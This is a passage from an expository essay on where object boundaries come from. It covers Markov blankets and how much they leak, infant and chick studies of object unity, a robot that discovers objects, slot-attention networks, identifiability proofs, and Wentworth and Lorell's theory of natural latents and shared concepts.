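The knee-jerk network supports them. The doctor's hammer belongs to the blanket of the brain's command, yet nobody would count it as part of the boundary between the patient and the world. Blankets also change with the network's level of detail. If someone adds the tendon, the muscle and the sensory nerve between the hammer and the spinal neurons, the nerve replaces the hammer in the neurons' blanket, although nothing about the leg has changed. Formal definitions allow for this. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026), for example, defines a blanket relative to a given set of variables.

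Some of Friston's followers had claimed more. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper in which Ramstead and others write of "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". Later in the same paper, Ramstead and his co-authors write of "placing" a blanket around the human species, which sounds more like a decision by the researchers. By 2025 Ramstead's position was closer to that of his critics. He and Beck write that their labels are useful for prediction, generalisation and compression, but that they don't intend to give the labelled objects any metaphysical significance.

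Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, defend the stronger reading. When a model predicts well, they argue, the likely reason is that the relations among its variables match relations in the world, so its success is evidence about the world's structure. This view is a form of structural realism. Contour lines on a map are similar, since the lines don't exist on the hillside, but the ground is steeper where they are closer together. They also deny that having many blankets in one system is a problem. A scientist's interests may determine which set of dependencies to study, but the other sets can be just as real.

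Another reply is that people know everything through models. If belonging to a model made a boundary unreal, electrons and tectonic plates would be unreal too, so the objection wouldn't be specific to blankets. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that being part of a model is itself a defect. But it doesn't help us choose between two models of the same leg, and that choice determines where the blanket goes.

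The two sides are closer than they sound. Kiefer and Hohwy are right that once someone has fixed the variables, whether b separates z from s is a matter of fact. But a great many boundaries meet this condition at once, including ones that nobody would call the edge of an object. Kiefer and Hohwy also say that we can tell organisms from their environments "well enough without" the free energy principle, and that the principle is interesting because it explains how organisms maintain their boundaries. If so, the blanket condition describes a boundary that people have already found by other means.

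### Leaky boundaries

Real boundaries are rarely perfect. Heat passes through the wall of a cup, and a few seconds of sound can pass through the wall of a house without anyone measuring it. The usual measure of the leak is the conditional mutual information,

I(S;Z | B) = the average of log₂ [ p(s, z | b) / ( p(s | b) p(z | b) ) ].

The statistical dependence that remains between inside and outside, given the boundary, is zero if the separation is exact. Otherwise someone has to decide how much dependence to accept. If the limit is very strict, two people in conversation might count as one object, because each affects the other in ways that no list of boundary measurements fully captures. A very loose limit lets almost any line count as a boundary.

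*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) measured the leak in a simulated chemical reaction. The reaction produces round spots that grow, divide, compete for the chemical they consume, and die. Pearson located each spot from the concentration of the chemical it produces, and compared the average concentration in the spot's core with the average in a ring just outside. The sample had about 96,000 spot observations.

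The natural candidate for a blanket was the flow of the two chemicals across the spot's edge. By a linear measure, taking the flow into account removed 38 to 40 percent of the variance that the inside and outside shared. But by a measure that also detects nonlinear relations, the information they shared rose from about 0.11 bits to 0.19 bits when Pearson took the flow into account.

The explanation is the same as for the kicked leg. The flow of chemicals depends on the difference in concentration between the inside and the outside, so it is a common effect of both. Once the flow is known, learning about one side reveals more about the other. Using the concentration at the edge instead of the flow reduced the information shared between the two sides by about a fifth, which still left them far from separated.

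Pearson then tried thicker boundaries, made from the flow plus a band of the surrounding chemicals, and measured the leak to the region beyond the band. The spots had a radius of about 21 pixels. For comparison, Pearson repeated the test on disks of the same size placed where there was no spot. (The outside region was measured slightly differently here, so the leak with no band is larger than before.)

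| Width of band | Leak for spots | Leak for empty disks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 bits | 0.31 bits |
| 8 pixels | 0.13 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 16 pixels | 0.05 bits | About 0 |
| 24 pixels | About 0 | About 0 |

The thickness of the boundary therefore depends on the tolerance. Accepting a leak of 0.2 bits requires a band of 8 pixels, and lowering the limit to 0.1 bits requires 16. At 24 pixels the spots have a good approximate blanket, but so does any empty patch of the same size. Chemicals that spread only by diffusion produce this kind of separation around any region. The spots differ from their surroundings only in needing an extra 8 pixels.

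Pearson tested single moments, so the result doesn't rule out a thin blanket defined over whole histories, the kind Beck and Ramstead use. It also covers only one chemical system. But it counts against the idea that short-range forces automatically give each organism-like thing a thin blanket.

An agent that wants to predict need not choose the tolerance arbitrarily. The leak is exactly the number of extra bits the agent needs per observation if it describes the inside and outside separately once it knows the boundary. A rule describing the remaining connection, like a decoder, has to save more bits than it takes to state. If the leak is 0.05 bits per observation and the rule takes 1,000 bits, an agent with fewer than 20,000 observations does better to treat the boundary as sealed.

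## How infants, robots and neural networks come to find objects

Beck and Ramstead designed their algorithm to look for an inside, a boundary and an environment. Four-month-old infants know no words, so nobody can tell them where objects end, and they can hardly grasp anything. The boundaries they draw must therefore come from what they have seen and whatever they inherited through evolution.

### The rod behind the block

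In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed infants of about four months a black rod that slid from side to side behind a wooden block, with only its two ends visible. Infants gradually lose interest in a repeated display and look longer when something new appears. Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the researchers removed the block and showed in turn a complete rod and two pieces of rod separated by a gap. An infant who had perceived one long object behind the block should look longer at the two pieces, because they would be new.

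The table shows how many seconds longer infants looked when each test display first appeared.

| What the infants saw first | Complete object | Broken object |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moving behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Only the top of the rod moving | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Rod and block moving together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Rod above the block and red polygon below, moving together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

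When the two visible ends of the rod moved together, infants treated the complete rod as familiar and the broken one as surprising. When the rod was still, they had no preference. Another test, with a wider gap, showed that they had noticed the visible ends, so they apparently had no expectation about the hidden part. Infants even treated the rod and a speckled polygon of a different colour and shape as one object when the two moved together.

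For half of the infants in the moving-rod group, the rod behind the block was actually two separate pieces moving in step. The infants could not have known this from what they saw, because the visible parts of a single rod would have moved the same way.

Kellman and Spelke concluded that infants do not simply prefer the simplest arrangement, as the Gestalt psychologists had thought. A still rod with aligned ends of the same colour is simpler as one object, and adults see it that way, but infants did not seem to. This counts against the idea that infants look for the shortest description of a scene. A defender of that idea could reply that grouping the ends saves bits at every change of velocity if they move together, but only once if they are merely aligned. But infants also ignore large differences in appearance. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) reports that three-month-olds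 treat two touching objects of different colours, textures and shapes as one unit until one of them moves separately. Infants can detect alignment and symmetry, but they do not seem to use them to find objects.

### How much is there from the start

In *Initial knowledge* (1994), Spelke sums up what infants assume about objects in three principles:

- **Cohesion:** an object stays connected and keeps its boundaries as it moves.
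- **Continuity:** an object follows one unbroken path and does not pass through other objects.
- **Contact:** objects affect each other's motion only if they touch.

She argues that infants could not have learned these principles. To learn that unsupported things fall, a child has to recognise the cup that lost its support as the cup that fell. If the child needs the principles to pick out the cup, the child must have them before learning anything about cups. She adds that six-month-olds expect continuity but not inertia, even though they see evidence of inertia all the time and lose sight of objects whenever they look away.

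Spelke points out that anything that breaks the principles does not count as an object, so it cannot be a counterexample. The fact that people keep the principles for life is therefore weak evidence that they are true. Better evidence is that solid things of ordinary size do not jump from place to place. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2023) still defends early systems of core knowledge and now counts six of them.

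Newborns complicate this account. According to *Development of Perceptual Completion Originates in Information Acquisition* (Johnson, Davidow and colleagues, 2008), newborns who have watched the moving rod later look longer at the complete one, as if they had seen two pieces. Two-month-olds fall in between. Among 20 infants aged two to three months, seeing one rod correlated strongly with how they scanned the display, but not with how well they distinguished directions of motion. Johnson and colleagues think infants learn to see whole objects by learning where to look. The causation could also run the other way, since an infant who already sees one rod has a reason to look back and forth between its ends.

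Other experiments suggest that newborns can see the rod's visible ends as one object in suitable conditions. In *Perceptual Completion in Newborn Human Infants*, Valenza, Leo and Simion (2006) made the rod jump between two positions instead of sliding, and infants about three days old responded as if it were whole. Johnson and colleagues doubt this interpretation, partly because newborns can also detect smooth motion, so it is unclear why only jumps should work. In *Early development of object unity*, Valenza and Bulf (2011) later found the same response whether the block was real or illusory.

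Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which they can't do with infants. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in a virtual world where no object ever hid another. The chicks still passed tests of whether they expected hidden objects to continue to exist. This is strong evidence that chicks don't need to see objects being hidden to develop this expectation. People's assumptions may be more flexible, at least about events on a screen. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents*, found that people set these assumptions aside after seeing a little counterevidence.

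Neural networks can show what a learner could acquire starting without any knowledge of objects. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, trained networks to give similar codes to video frames less than about a third of a second apart and different codes to other frames, then tested the networks on 16 objects that combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks grouped these objects by colour. After training on video from cameras that people wore on their heads, all but the smallest networks grouped them by shape. The same happened after training on 80,000 simulated views from a chick's chamber that contained a single rotating object. Networks that saw too few different views did not learn to do this.

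The training also randomly altered the colours of most images, which would teach any network to rely less on colour. Pandey and colleagues address this by showing that a simulated retina can replace these artificial changes. But they tested category boundaries, so their results don't show that the networks could tell where one object ends and another begins.

What a learner looks at also affects how well it learns to recognise objects. In *Toddlers’ Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* (2026), models trained on what toddlers looked at during a single 12-minute play session learned to recognise objects from new angles better than models trained on what adults looked at. Toddlers look for a long time at things they are holding, and often turn them.

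A larger video model comes closer to the infant experiments. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that a network called V-JEPA made larger prediction errors on impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, than on possible ones. It picked out the impossible clip 98 percent of the time on one simulated test, but only 62 percent on a set of filmed scenes. V-JEPA learned by predicting its own features for the missing parts of videos. Similar networks that predicted raw pixels did little better than chance.

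These results weaken Spelke's argument that a learner must be able to pick out objects before it can learn about them. But the networks still started with built-in assumptions. Pandey and colleagues trained theirs on the assumption that what is in view rarely changes completely in a third of a second, which is close to continuity. Sinha, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Temporal Scaffolding of Sensory Organization* that brains may rely mainly on regularities in time to divide all their sensations into objects and events.

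### A robot that assumes nothing moves

Modayil and Kuipers, in *Bootstrap Learning for Object Discovery* (2004), built a robot that found objects by starting from a false assumption, that the world stands still. It worked in five steps:

1. The robot measured the distance to nearby surfaces with a laser, used the readings to build a map, and marked every map cell that it had ever found empty.
2. If a later reading landed in one of those cells, something must have moved there.
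3. The robot grouped such readings when they were less than half a metre apart.
4. It followed each group from scan to scan, and counted any group that it could follow as an object.
5. If an object stayed still while the robot drove around it, the robot combined its views into a shape. It compared this with the shapes it knew and started a new category if none was close enough.

The robot therefore treated a bin that had stood in the same place from the beginning as part of the background, like a wall, but treated the same bin as an object if someone put it in a space the robot had seen empty. It treated two people who walked close together as one object, and as two new objects when they separated. The researchers chose the half-metre limit, but changing their settings by 20 percent made little difference.

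In later work, Modayil and Kuipers (2007), in *Autonomous Development of a Grounded Object Ontology by a Learning Robot*, let the robot make random movements and learn how they affected the objects it had found. It could then push a bin across two metres of floor, leaving it 9 centimetres from the target on average, and it succeeded in all ten attempts. Modayil and Kuipers use "object" for a hypothesis in the robot's knowledge that explains a group of readings, rather than for a thing in the world. The pushing is still evidence that the hypothesis was right about something, because the readings the robot had grouped moved together when it pushed.

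### Slots that compete for an image

Many neural networks that find objects in images use slot attention, which Francesco Locatello and colleagues introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020). A slot is a short list of numbers that can describe any single thing in an image.

1. The network turns the image into a grid of features, each of which describes what is at one place.
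2. The slots start with random values, so no slot has a special role.
3. Each feature divides its attention among the slots according to how well it matches them. If it scores 2 with slot A and 0 with slot B, A gets e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 percent, and B gets the other 12 percent.
4. Each slot updates itself from a weighted average of the features it attracted. Slot A now resembles those features more closely, so it will attract more of them in the next round. The network usually runs steps 3 and 4 three times.
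5. Each slot produces its own picture and a mask that says where the picture should show. The network combines these and compares the result with the original image.

Training reduces the error in the final step without anyone marking where the objects are. One slot has too little room to describe a whole scene well, so the slots work better if they specialise, much like Hu's competing codes. On computer-generated images of simple solids, the slots' groupings scored about 99 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the real objects and 0 is chance.

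Everyday photographs were much harder. A slot that has to rebuild pixels does well by getting the colours of large areas right, so the slots tended to divide photographs into patches of similar colour or blocks of neighbouring pixels. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2023), Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues improved on this by having the slots rebuild the features of another network, trained on unlabelled photographs, instead of the pixels. The boundaries then depended on the decoder, the part that does the rebuilding. One decoder tended to separate individual things and another to put several things of the same kind into one slot.

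*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Alexander Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) compares slots with a simpler method, in which a segmentation model cuts the image into pieces and a second network encodes each piece separately. This method worked much better than slots, even on unfamiliar kinds of image. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the field has largely achieved its goal of representing objects separately, although how much this helps with other tasks is less clear. But the segmentation models learned from outlines that people had drawn or checked, so their success doesn't show that a learner would find the same boundaries without human help.

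### Why data alone cannot decide

In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that no learner can identify the true factors behind its data without built-in assumptions (*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*). Two discs are enough to illustrate the idea.

Suppose every image shows one disc on an upper track and another on a lower track. Their positions, x₁ and x₂, vary independently, and both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Now define

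u₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and u₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

u₁ measures how far to the right the pair is as a whole, and u₂ measures how far the upper disc is ahead of the lower one. If we plot x₁ against x₂ for many images, the points form a round cloud. Changing to u₁ and u₂ turns the cloud by 45 degrees and flips it over, but its shape stays the same. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same bell curve as x₁ and x₂.

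A model can therefore pick values for u₁ and u₂, convert them back into positions and draw the discs. It gives every image the same probability as a model that uses x₁ and x₂, so no amount of data can distinguish the two models. Turning the cloud by other angles gives infinitely many more such models. If the factors don't follow bell curves, we can stretch each one until it does, turn the cloud and undo the stretching.

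These two models make the same predictions about every image, whereas "green" and "grue" would give different predictions in 2100. The models differ only if someone interferes. Pushing the upper disc changes one variable in the first model and both in the second.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks using the leading methods of the time. How well a network separated the true factors depended more on its random starting values and its settings than on the method.

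### When a learner can be sure of finding the objects

The proof leaves open which assumptions would be enough. In 2023 Jack Brady and colleagues gave two in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*.

They first assume that each pixel depends on at most one object. Under this assumption, u₁ and u₂ cannot describe separate objects, because the pixels of the upper disc depend on both.

They also assume that no object divides into independent parts. For any set of pixels, we can count the independent ways in which they change when the object's variables change slightly. This count is called the rank. However we divide an object's pixels into sets A and B, the condition requires

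rank(A) + rank(B) > rank(A and B together).

If the rod only slides from side to side, the pixels at its top can change in one way, and so can those at its bottom, but the whole rod can also change in only one way. The parts' total, 1 + 1, is greater than the whole's 1, so the rod counts as one object. Each disc can also change in one way, but the two discs together can change in two. Here the parts' total equals the whole's, so the discs count as two objects. The condition groups whatever always moves together, as the infants do.

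If images meet both conditions, and a network reconstructs them perfectly using a decoder in which each pixel also depends on only one slot, then each slot will describe exactly one object. Only the order of the slots and the way each one encodes its object remain arbitrary.

Photographs often break the first condition. The brightness of a painted wall, for example, depends on both the paint and the lamp. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, a 2025 conference paper, Brady and another group of colleagues relaxed the condition. They require only that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. In the simplest version, each pixel depends on one object. The second version lets objects add their effects together, and the third also allows simple products, such as the lamp's brightness times the paint's reflectance. They proved that learners can recover the objects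 in all three cases, and they expect the same for more complex interactions. They tested only computer-generated images.

These conditions describe both the world and the learner. If the images meet them but the decoder can mix objects freely, nothing rules out u₁ and u₂. If only the decoder meets them, the network will still fill its slots, but the slots may not match objects.

Even the part about the world depends on the sensor. A lens sends light from different places to different pixels. If an engineer replaced the pixel values with an equal number of weighted sums, each including every pixel, the new record would contain the same information. But every number in it would depend on every object, so the first condition would fail.

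Which objects a learner finds also depends on what moves in the images it sees. If a desk never moves while its drawer slides in and out, only the drawer's pixels change, and the drawer alone counts as an object. If people also push the desk around, the desk and drawer together count as one object. A learner that saw only images of the unmoved desk would be right about those images, just as the robot was right to treat an unmoved bin as part of the background.

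### Wholes, parts and subparts

Someone who clicks on a shirt in a photograph might mean the shirt, its pocket or the person wearing it. Segment Anything, a model that Meta released in 2023, outlines whatever a user clicks on. When a click is ambiguous, the model can return three outlines, usually of a whole, a part and a subpart. In training, only the best of the three counted towards the model's error, so training did not require it to pick the one the user meant.

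Models can learn these nested boundaries without human outlines. In *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024), XuDong Wang and colleagues described UnSAM, a version that did this by grouping similar features into large segments and then finding smaller groups within them. Its results were competitive with the original model's. A 2025 successor, UnSAMv2, lets the user choose how fine the segments should be. With SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, a user can type a short phrase such as "striped shirt", and the model outlines everything that fits. An image contains many possible boundaries, but the user still has to say which level they want.

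Motion can narrow the choice of where to draw object boundaries. In *Discovering and Using Spelke Segments* (2025), Rahul Venkatesh and colleagues trained a video model called SpelkeNet to predict how things will move. They gave it still photographs and had it predict what would move if someone poked a particular spot. They repeated this for many pokes and grouped the pixels that were predicted to move together into one object. On a test set of things that move as a unit, these groups matched the correct outlines better than those from the segmentation model Segment Anything.

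Poking a mug's handle moves the whole mug, so this method would normally count the handle and the mug as one object. A hard enough blow would break the handle off. The objects a learner finds by poking therefore depend on how hard it pokes, and a model trained on videos of people will learn mostly from the effects of forces that human hands apply.

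## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

Suppose Alice has learned the model of the sliding discs that uses each disc's position, and Bob has learned the one that uses the position of the pair and the gap between them. No observation could favor one model over the other. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous for scientific theories. Alice and Bob can still understand each other, because each can calculate the other's two numbers from their own.

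In general, nothing guarantees that one agent's concepts can be translated into another's. Alice and Bob might explain the same observations with different latent variables, and it might be impossible to work out Alice's from Bob's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers a case where Alice knows only that Bob's predictions match hers and that his latent variables explain why one part of the data is related to another. It proves exactly which of her own latent variables she can then be sure of recovering from his.

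### Mediators and redundant variables

In the bag of trick coins from earlier, half the coins favour heads nine to one and half favour tails nine to one. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forty times. X₁ is the first twenty tosses and X₂ is the last twenty.

A latent variable Λ is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given Λ. For example, the two batches are conditionally independent given the kind of coin.

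A variable Λ′ is redundant if either part alone is enough to work it out, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which you can tell from any small patch of it in a photograph. The kind of coin is very nearly redundant, because someone who sees twenty tosses and guesses from the majority will be wrong less than once in 100,000 times. The remaining uncertainty, H(Λ′ | X₁) or H(Λ′ | X₂), measures how far a variable is from being exactly redundant.

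A natural latent is a variable that is both a mediator, meaning it contains enough information to explain all the dependence between the parts, and redundant, meaning it contains only information present in each part. The full record of the first twenty tosses is a mediator, but nobody could reconstruct it from the second twenty, so it is not redundant. The kind of coin comes very close to meeting both conditions.

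### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Suppose Λ is a mediator between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over the same two parts, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. For example, if each took one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, they would disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is zero only when p is 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

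The result also holds approximately. If ε_med is the dependence that the mediator leaves unexplained, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the errors in recovering Λ′ from each part, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator, in the sense that any other contains at least the same information. It also determines every redundant variable, because it is a mediator. If two agents have natural latents over the same parts, each latent therefore determines the other, and the agents have the same concept under different names.

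### The translation theorem

One half of the theorem follows immediately. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever else his model contains, because Bob's latent is a mediator.

The other half of the result is that translation is guaranteed only if Alice's latent is natural. Suppose Alice has a mediator and wants to recover it from any latent that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which is a trivial choice but meets the condition, since someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be computable from X₂ alone as well. This makes it redundant, and a redundant mediator is a natural latent.

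The guarantee covers translation in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the record of the first twenty tosses, he can tell Alice which kind of coin it is, but she can't reconstruct his record from the kind of coin. Translation in both directions requires both latents to be natural.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which here means whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is a mediator between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one.

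Carol can work out the first batch's median exactly if she has that batch. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that if she has only the second batch, an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median remains. A rough check gives nearly the same figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Such biases make up about 6 percent of the range, and the uncertainty for them is about 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

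If we use 0.058 for both redundancy errors, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the errors is zero, so we can tighten the bound to 0.058 bits.

The median is still not a natural latent, because it accounts for less than 1 of the roughly 3.9 bits of information the two batches share. The bias accounts for all of them, but no single batch determines it exactly. Carol could round the bias, but coarser rounding leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained, and finer rounding makes the bias harder to recover from each batch. With continuous quantities, a natural latent is therefore usually approximate, and the approximation improves as each part contains more data.

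### Temperature, and cases with no natural latent

The standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two small regions, far enough apart not to affect each other directly and large enough to hold many molecules. Either region gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Collisions have scrambled nearly everything else, so once you know the temperature, X₁ gives almost no further information about X₂. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent.

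An exact natural latent exists only if the parts satisfy an exact constraint, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given the shared value. Many related things do not meet these conditions, such as the heights of a parent and an adult child. The heights are correlated, but you could not work out the same informative fact with certainty from each height alone. The genes and diet that explain the resemblance are a mediator, but they are not redundant because neither height determines them.

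Even the trick-coin example fails if each part is a single toss, because one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin. Alice's concept of two kinds of coin is a good one, but Bob might predict the second toss directly from the first, and then his model contains nothing from which she could recover her concept.

### What the agents must already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. Nearly identical predictions are not enough, as Wentworth and Lorell showed with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024).

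In the counterexample, a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, which is tiny for a million-bit message. But Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output share no information. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

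A single transmission of a million matching bits would overcome Bob's doubts. One reader replied that this is how ontologies ought to behave, because one decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up their subject. Wentworth and Lorell considered other measures of closeness and extra conditions on latents. They also proved that one way of constructing latents does carry over between similar predictions, but with an error that grows with the number of parts.

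Bob's latents must also explain all the dependence between the parts. A bounded agent often can't meet this condition. If Bob has only one bit for the state of a gas and records it as "hot" or "cold", Alice can't recover a temperature in degrees from his concept. The theorem still applies approximately, but the dependence Bob leaves unexplained adds to the error, which would be large here.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation a translation takes. If Bob stores the temperature encrypted with a fixed key, his latent determines Alice's, so the theorem holds, but Alice can't practically read his latent without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a milder version of this difficulty, saying that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

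### Who divides the data into parts

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind parts separated in space or time, but the mathematics allows any division, and different divisions can give different natural latents.

For example, if we cut each image of the discs into an upper and a lower half, each half contains one disc. The discs move independently, so the halves share no information and the natural latent is empty. If we instead cut the images into a left and a right half, a disc missing from one side must be on the other. If we ignore discs that lie across the middle, the natural latent is a 2-bit record of which side each disc is on.

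A reader of Wentworth's essay *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* gave another example. In a long row of random bits, an even number of randomly chosen bits flip at every step, so the row's parity (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s) never changes. If the parts are individual bits, parity is useless as a latent because you can't infer it from a single bit. But if the parts are the whole row now and the whole row much later, parity is an exact natural latent, because you can compute it from either row and the rows have nothing else in common.

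The theorem still leaves some room for choice, because it doesn't specify which parts two agents should use. Once they agree on the parts, whether a natural latent exists is a fact about the data that neither agent's way of modelling can change. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate could search for parts that have natural latents and name those.

One way to judge a latent is to divide the system in different ways and check whether the latent stays the same. Almost any two sizeable, well-separated regions of the gas give the same temperature, and so do two moments in time. Parity stays the same under only some divisions. Agents with bodies also have a reason to divide the world by place and time, since their senses and limbs act locally.

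### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem describes what follows if a natural latent exists, so it would be true even if none did. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the empirical claim that the world contains many natural latents and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them.

There are some theoretical reasons to expect this. An agent that predicts one thing from another with little room to store information should favour the smallest mediator. An agent that needs its conclusions to survive the loss of any one source of data should favour whatever is redundant. Where a natural latent exists, both agents end up with it. Wentworth and Lorell also point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the candidate meanings in mind before they hear the word. That is good evidence of agreement among humans, but humans also have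 similar brains and senses. (Similarities between separately trained neural networks are another source of evidence.)

The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when agents share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. Its main example is a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. One agent scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores points for black squares in the central four-by-four block and white squares around the rim. If both have limited memory, the first will think in halves and the second in centre and rim, even though they see the same board in the same way.

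Wentworth replied that agents don't need the same senses or goals to converge on the same abstractions. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but came to use both. He does require that general-purpose abilities be useful for an agent's goals and that the agent acquire them. If such agents failed to converge, he would count that as some of the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. He accepts that an agent could manage without natural abstractions, for example by simulating every particle, but it would need vastly more computing power or data.

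The condition about general-purpose abilities makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender could dismiss any agent with odd concepts as too narrow. Wentworth's reply also makes a more testable claim, that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete list. On this view, weak agents may use different items from the list, but they shouldn't use a continuous range of concepts between them. The board game is a poor test of this because the board starts out random. Its squares share no information, so there is no natural latent for the agents to find before anyone plays. Another reader pointed out that if both agents played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict what would happen.

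### Starting from the territory

Wentworth's main argument for the hypothesis, which he calls "territory-first" in *The Plan* (2025), is mostly about the physical world rather than minds. It begins with the same gas. Every collision multiplies uncertainty about the molecules' motion. If errors grow tenfold with each collision, an observer who measures a thousand times more precisely can predict only three collisions further ahead. Before long, the observer knows nothing useful beyond the quantities that collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the container. Wentworth says this applies equally to a human, an alien and a superintelligence, because none of them can measure with unlimited precision.

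The observer's goals matter less here than in the board game. Even someone who cares only about where one particular molecule will be in an hour can't predict that better than the energy, volume and number of molecules allow, so they have no use for other variables either.

*Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* suggests that the gas is typical in this respect. If a function from a million input bits to one output bit is chosen at random, someone who knows all but 50 of the inputs has almost no information about the output, less than a millionth of a billionth of a bit on average. Nearly all functions are like this. Real observers always lack some of the inputs, so they can predict only the unusual quantities that don't depend delicately on every detail. An ontology for prediction has to be built from those quantities.

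In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations*, Wentworth considers three kinds of answer to why a water bottle seems like a thing when its left half doesn't. The first is a guarantee of translation, as in the theorem. Agents want concepts that they can share with others and keep as they learn more. The second is the structure of the environment, as with the gas. The third is the structure of minds. Most of the possible networks that do a task well might pass information between their components in much the same form, although Wentworth says this may turn out to be false. If all three approaches led to the same ontology, he would take that as strong evidence that it was natural.

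That is still a hope. According to *The Plan*, natural latents show what information has to pass between parts of the world, but reveal much less about how to represent it. A physicist might learn from them that pressure, volume and temperature belong in the gas laws without learning the laws. One reader of *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* doubted the approach through minds because people regroup their concepts from one context to another, so a network's fixed components may not correspond to them.

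### Specialization

Unlike a gas, organisms and economies have parts with different jobs. Wentworth has another argument that applies to these systems, based on the economics of specialization.

Suppose two identical farms have ten workers each, and their owner wants both apples and bananas. If the number of crates of a fruit a farm produces is the square of the number of workers growing it, and both farms split their workers evenly between the fruits, they produce 50 crates of apples and 50 of bananas in total. If one farm grows only apples and the other only bananas, they produce 100 of each. But if output is the square root of the number of workers, specializing reduces the total for each fruit from about 4.5 crates to 3.2.

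With increasing returns, an owner who keeps making improvements ends up with two sharply different kinds of farm, even though the farms started out the same. With diminishing returns, the farms settle on the same trade-off between apples and bananas. *Framing Practicum*, an introduction to comparative advantage, explains that once two sites give up the same number of bananas for each extra apple, a little more specialization brings no gain. That shared rate is a redundant variable because an observer could work it out from either farm.

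Evolution also improves bodies under competing demands, so the same reasoning could explain why an animal has distinct muscle and liver cells instead of a continuous range between them. These divisions would exist whether or not anyone named them. However, the argument applies only to systems that some process has optimised, so it gives no reason to expect sharply separated kinds of clouds or mountains.

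### Whether the gas depends on its observer

Much of the case for the hypothesis rests on the example of a gas, but there are objections to that example. To calculate a gas's entropy in classical physics, a physicist counts the detailed states compatible with what they can measure. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of these states, and the physicist must group them into cells before counting. Classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of the cells. Without this grouping, called coarse-graining, the entropy of an isolated gas never increases. If the central quantity of thermodynamics depends on this choice, it seems wrong to say that observers simply discover thermodynamic variables in the gas.

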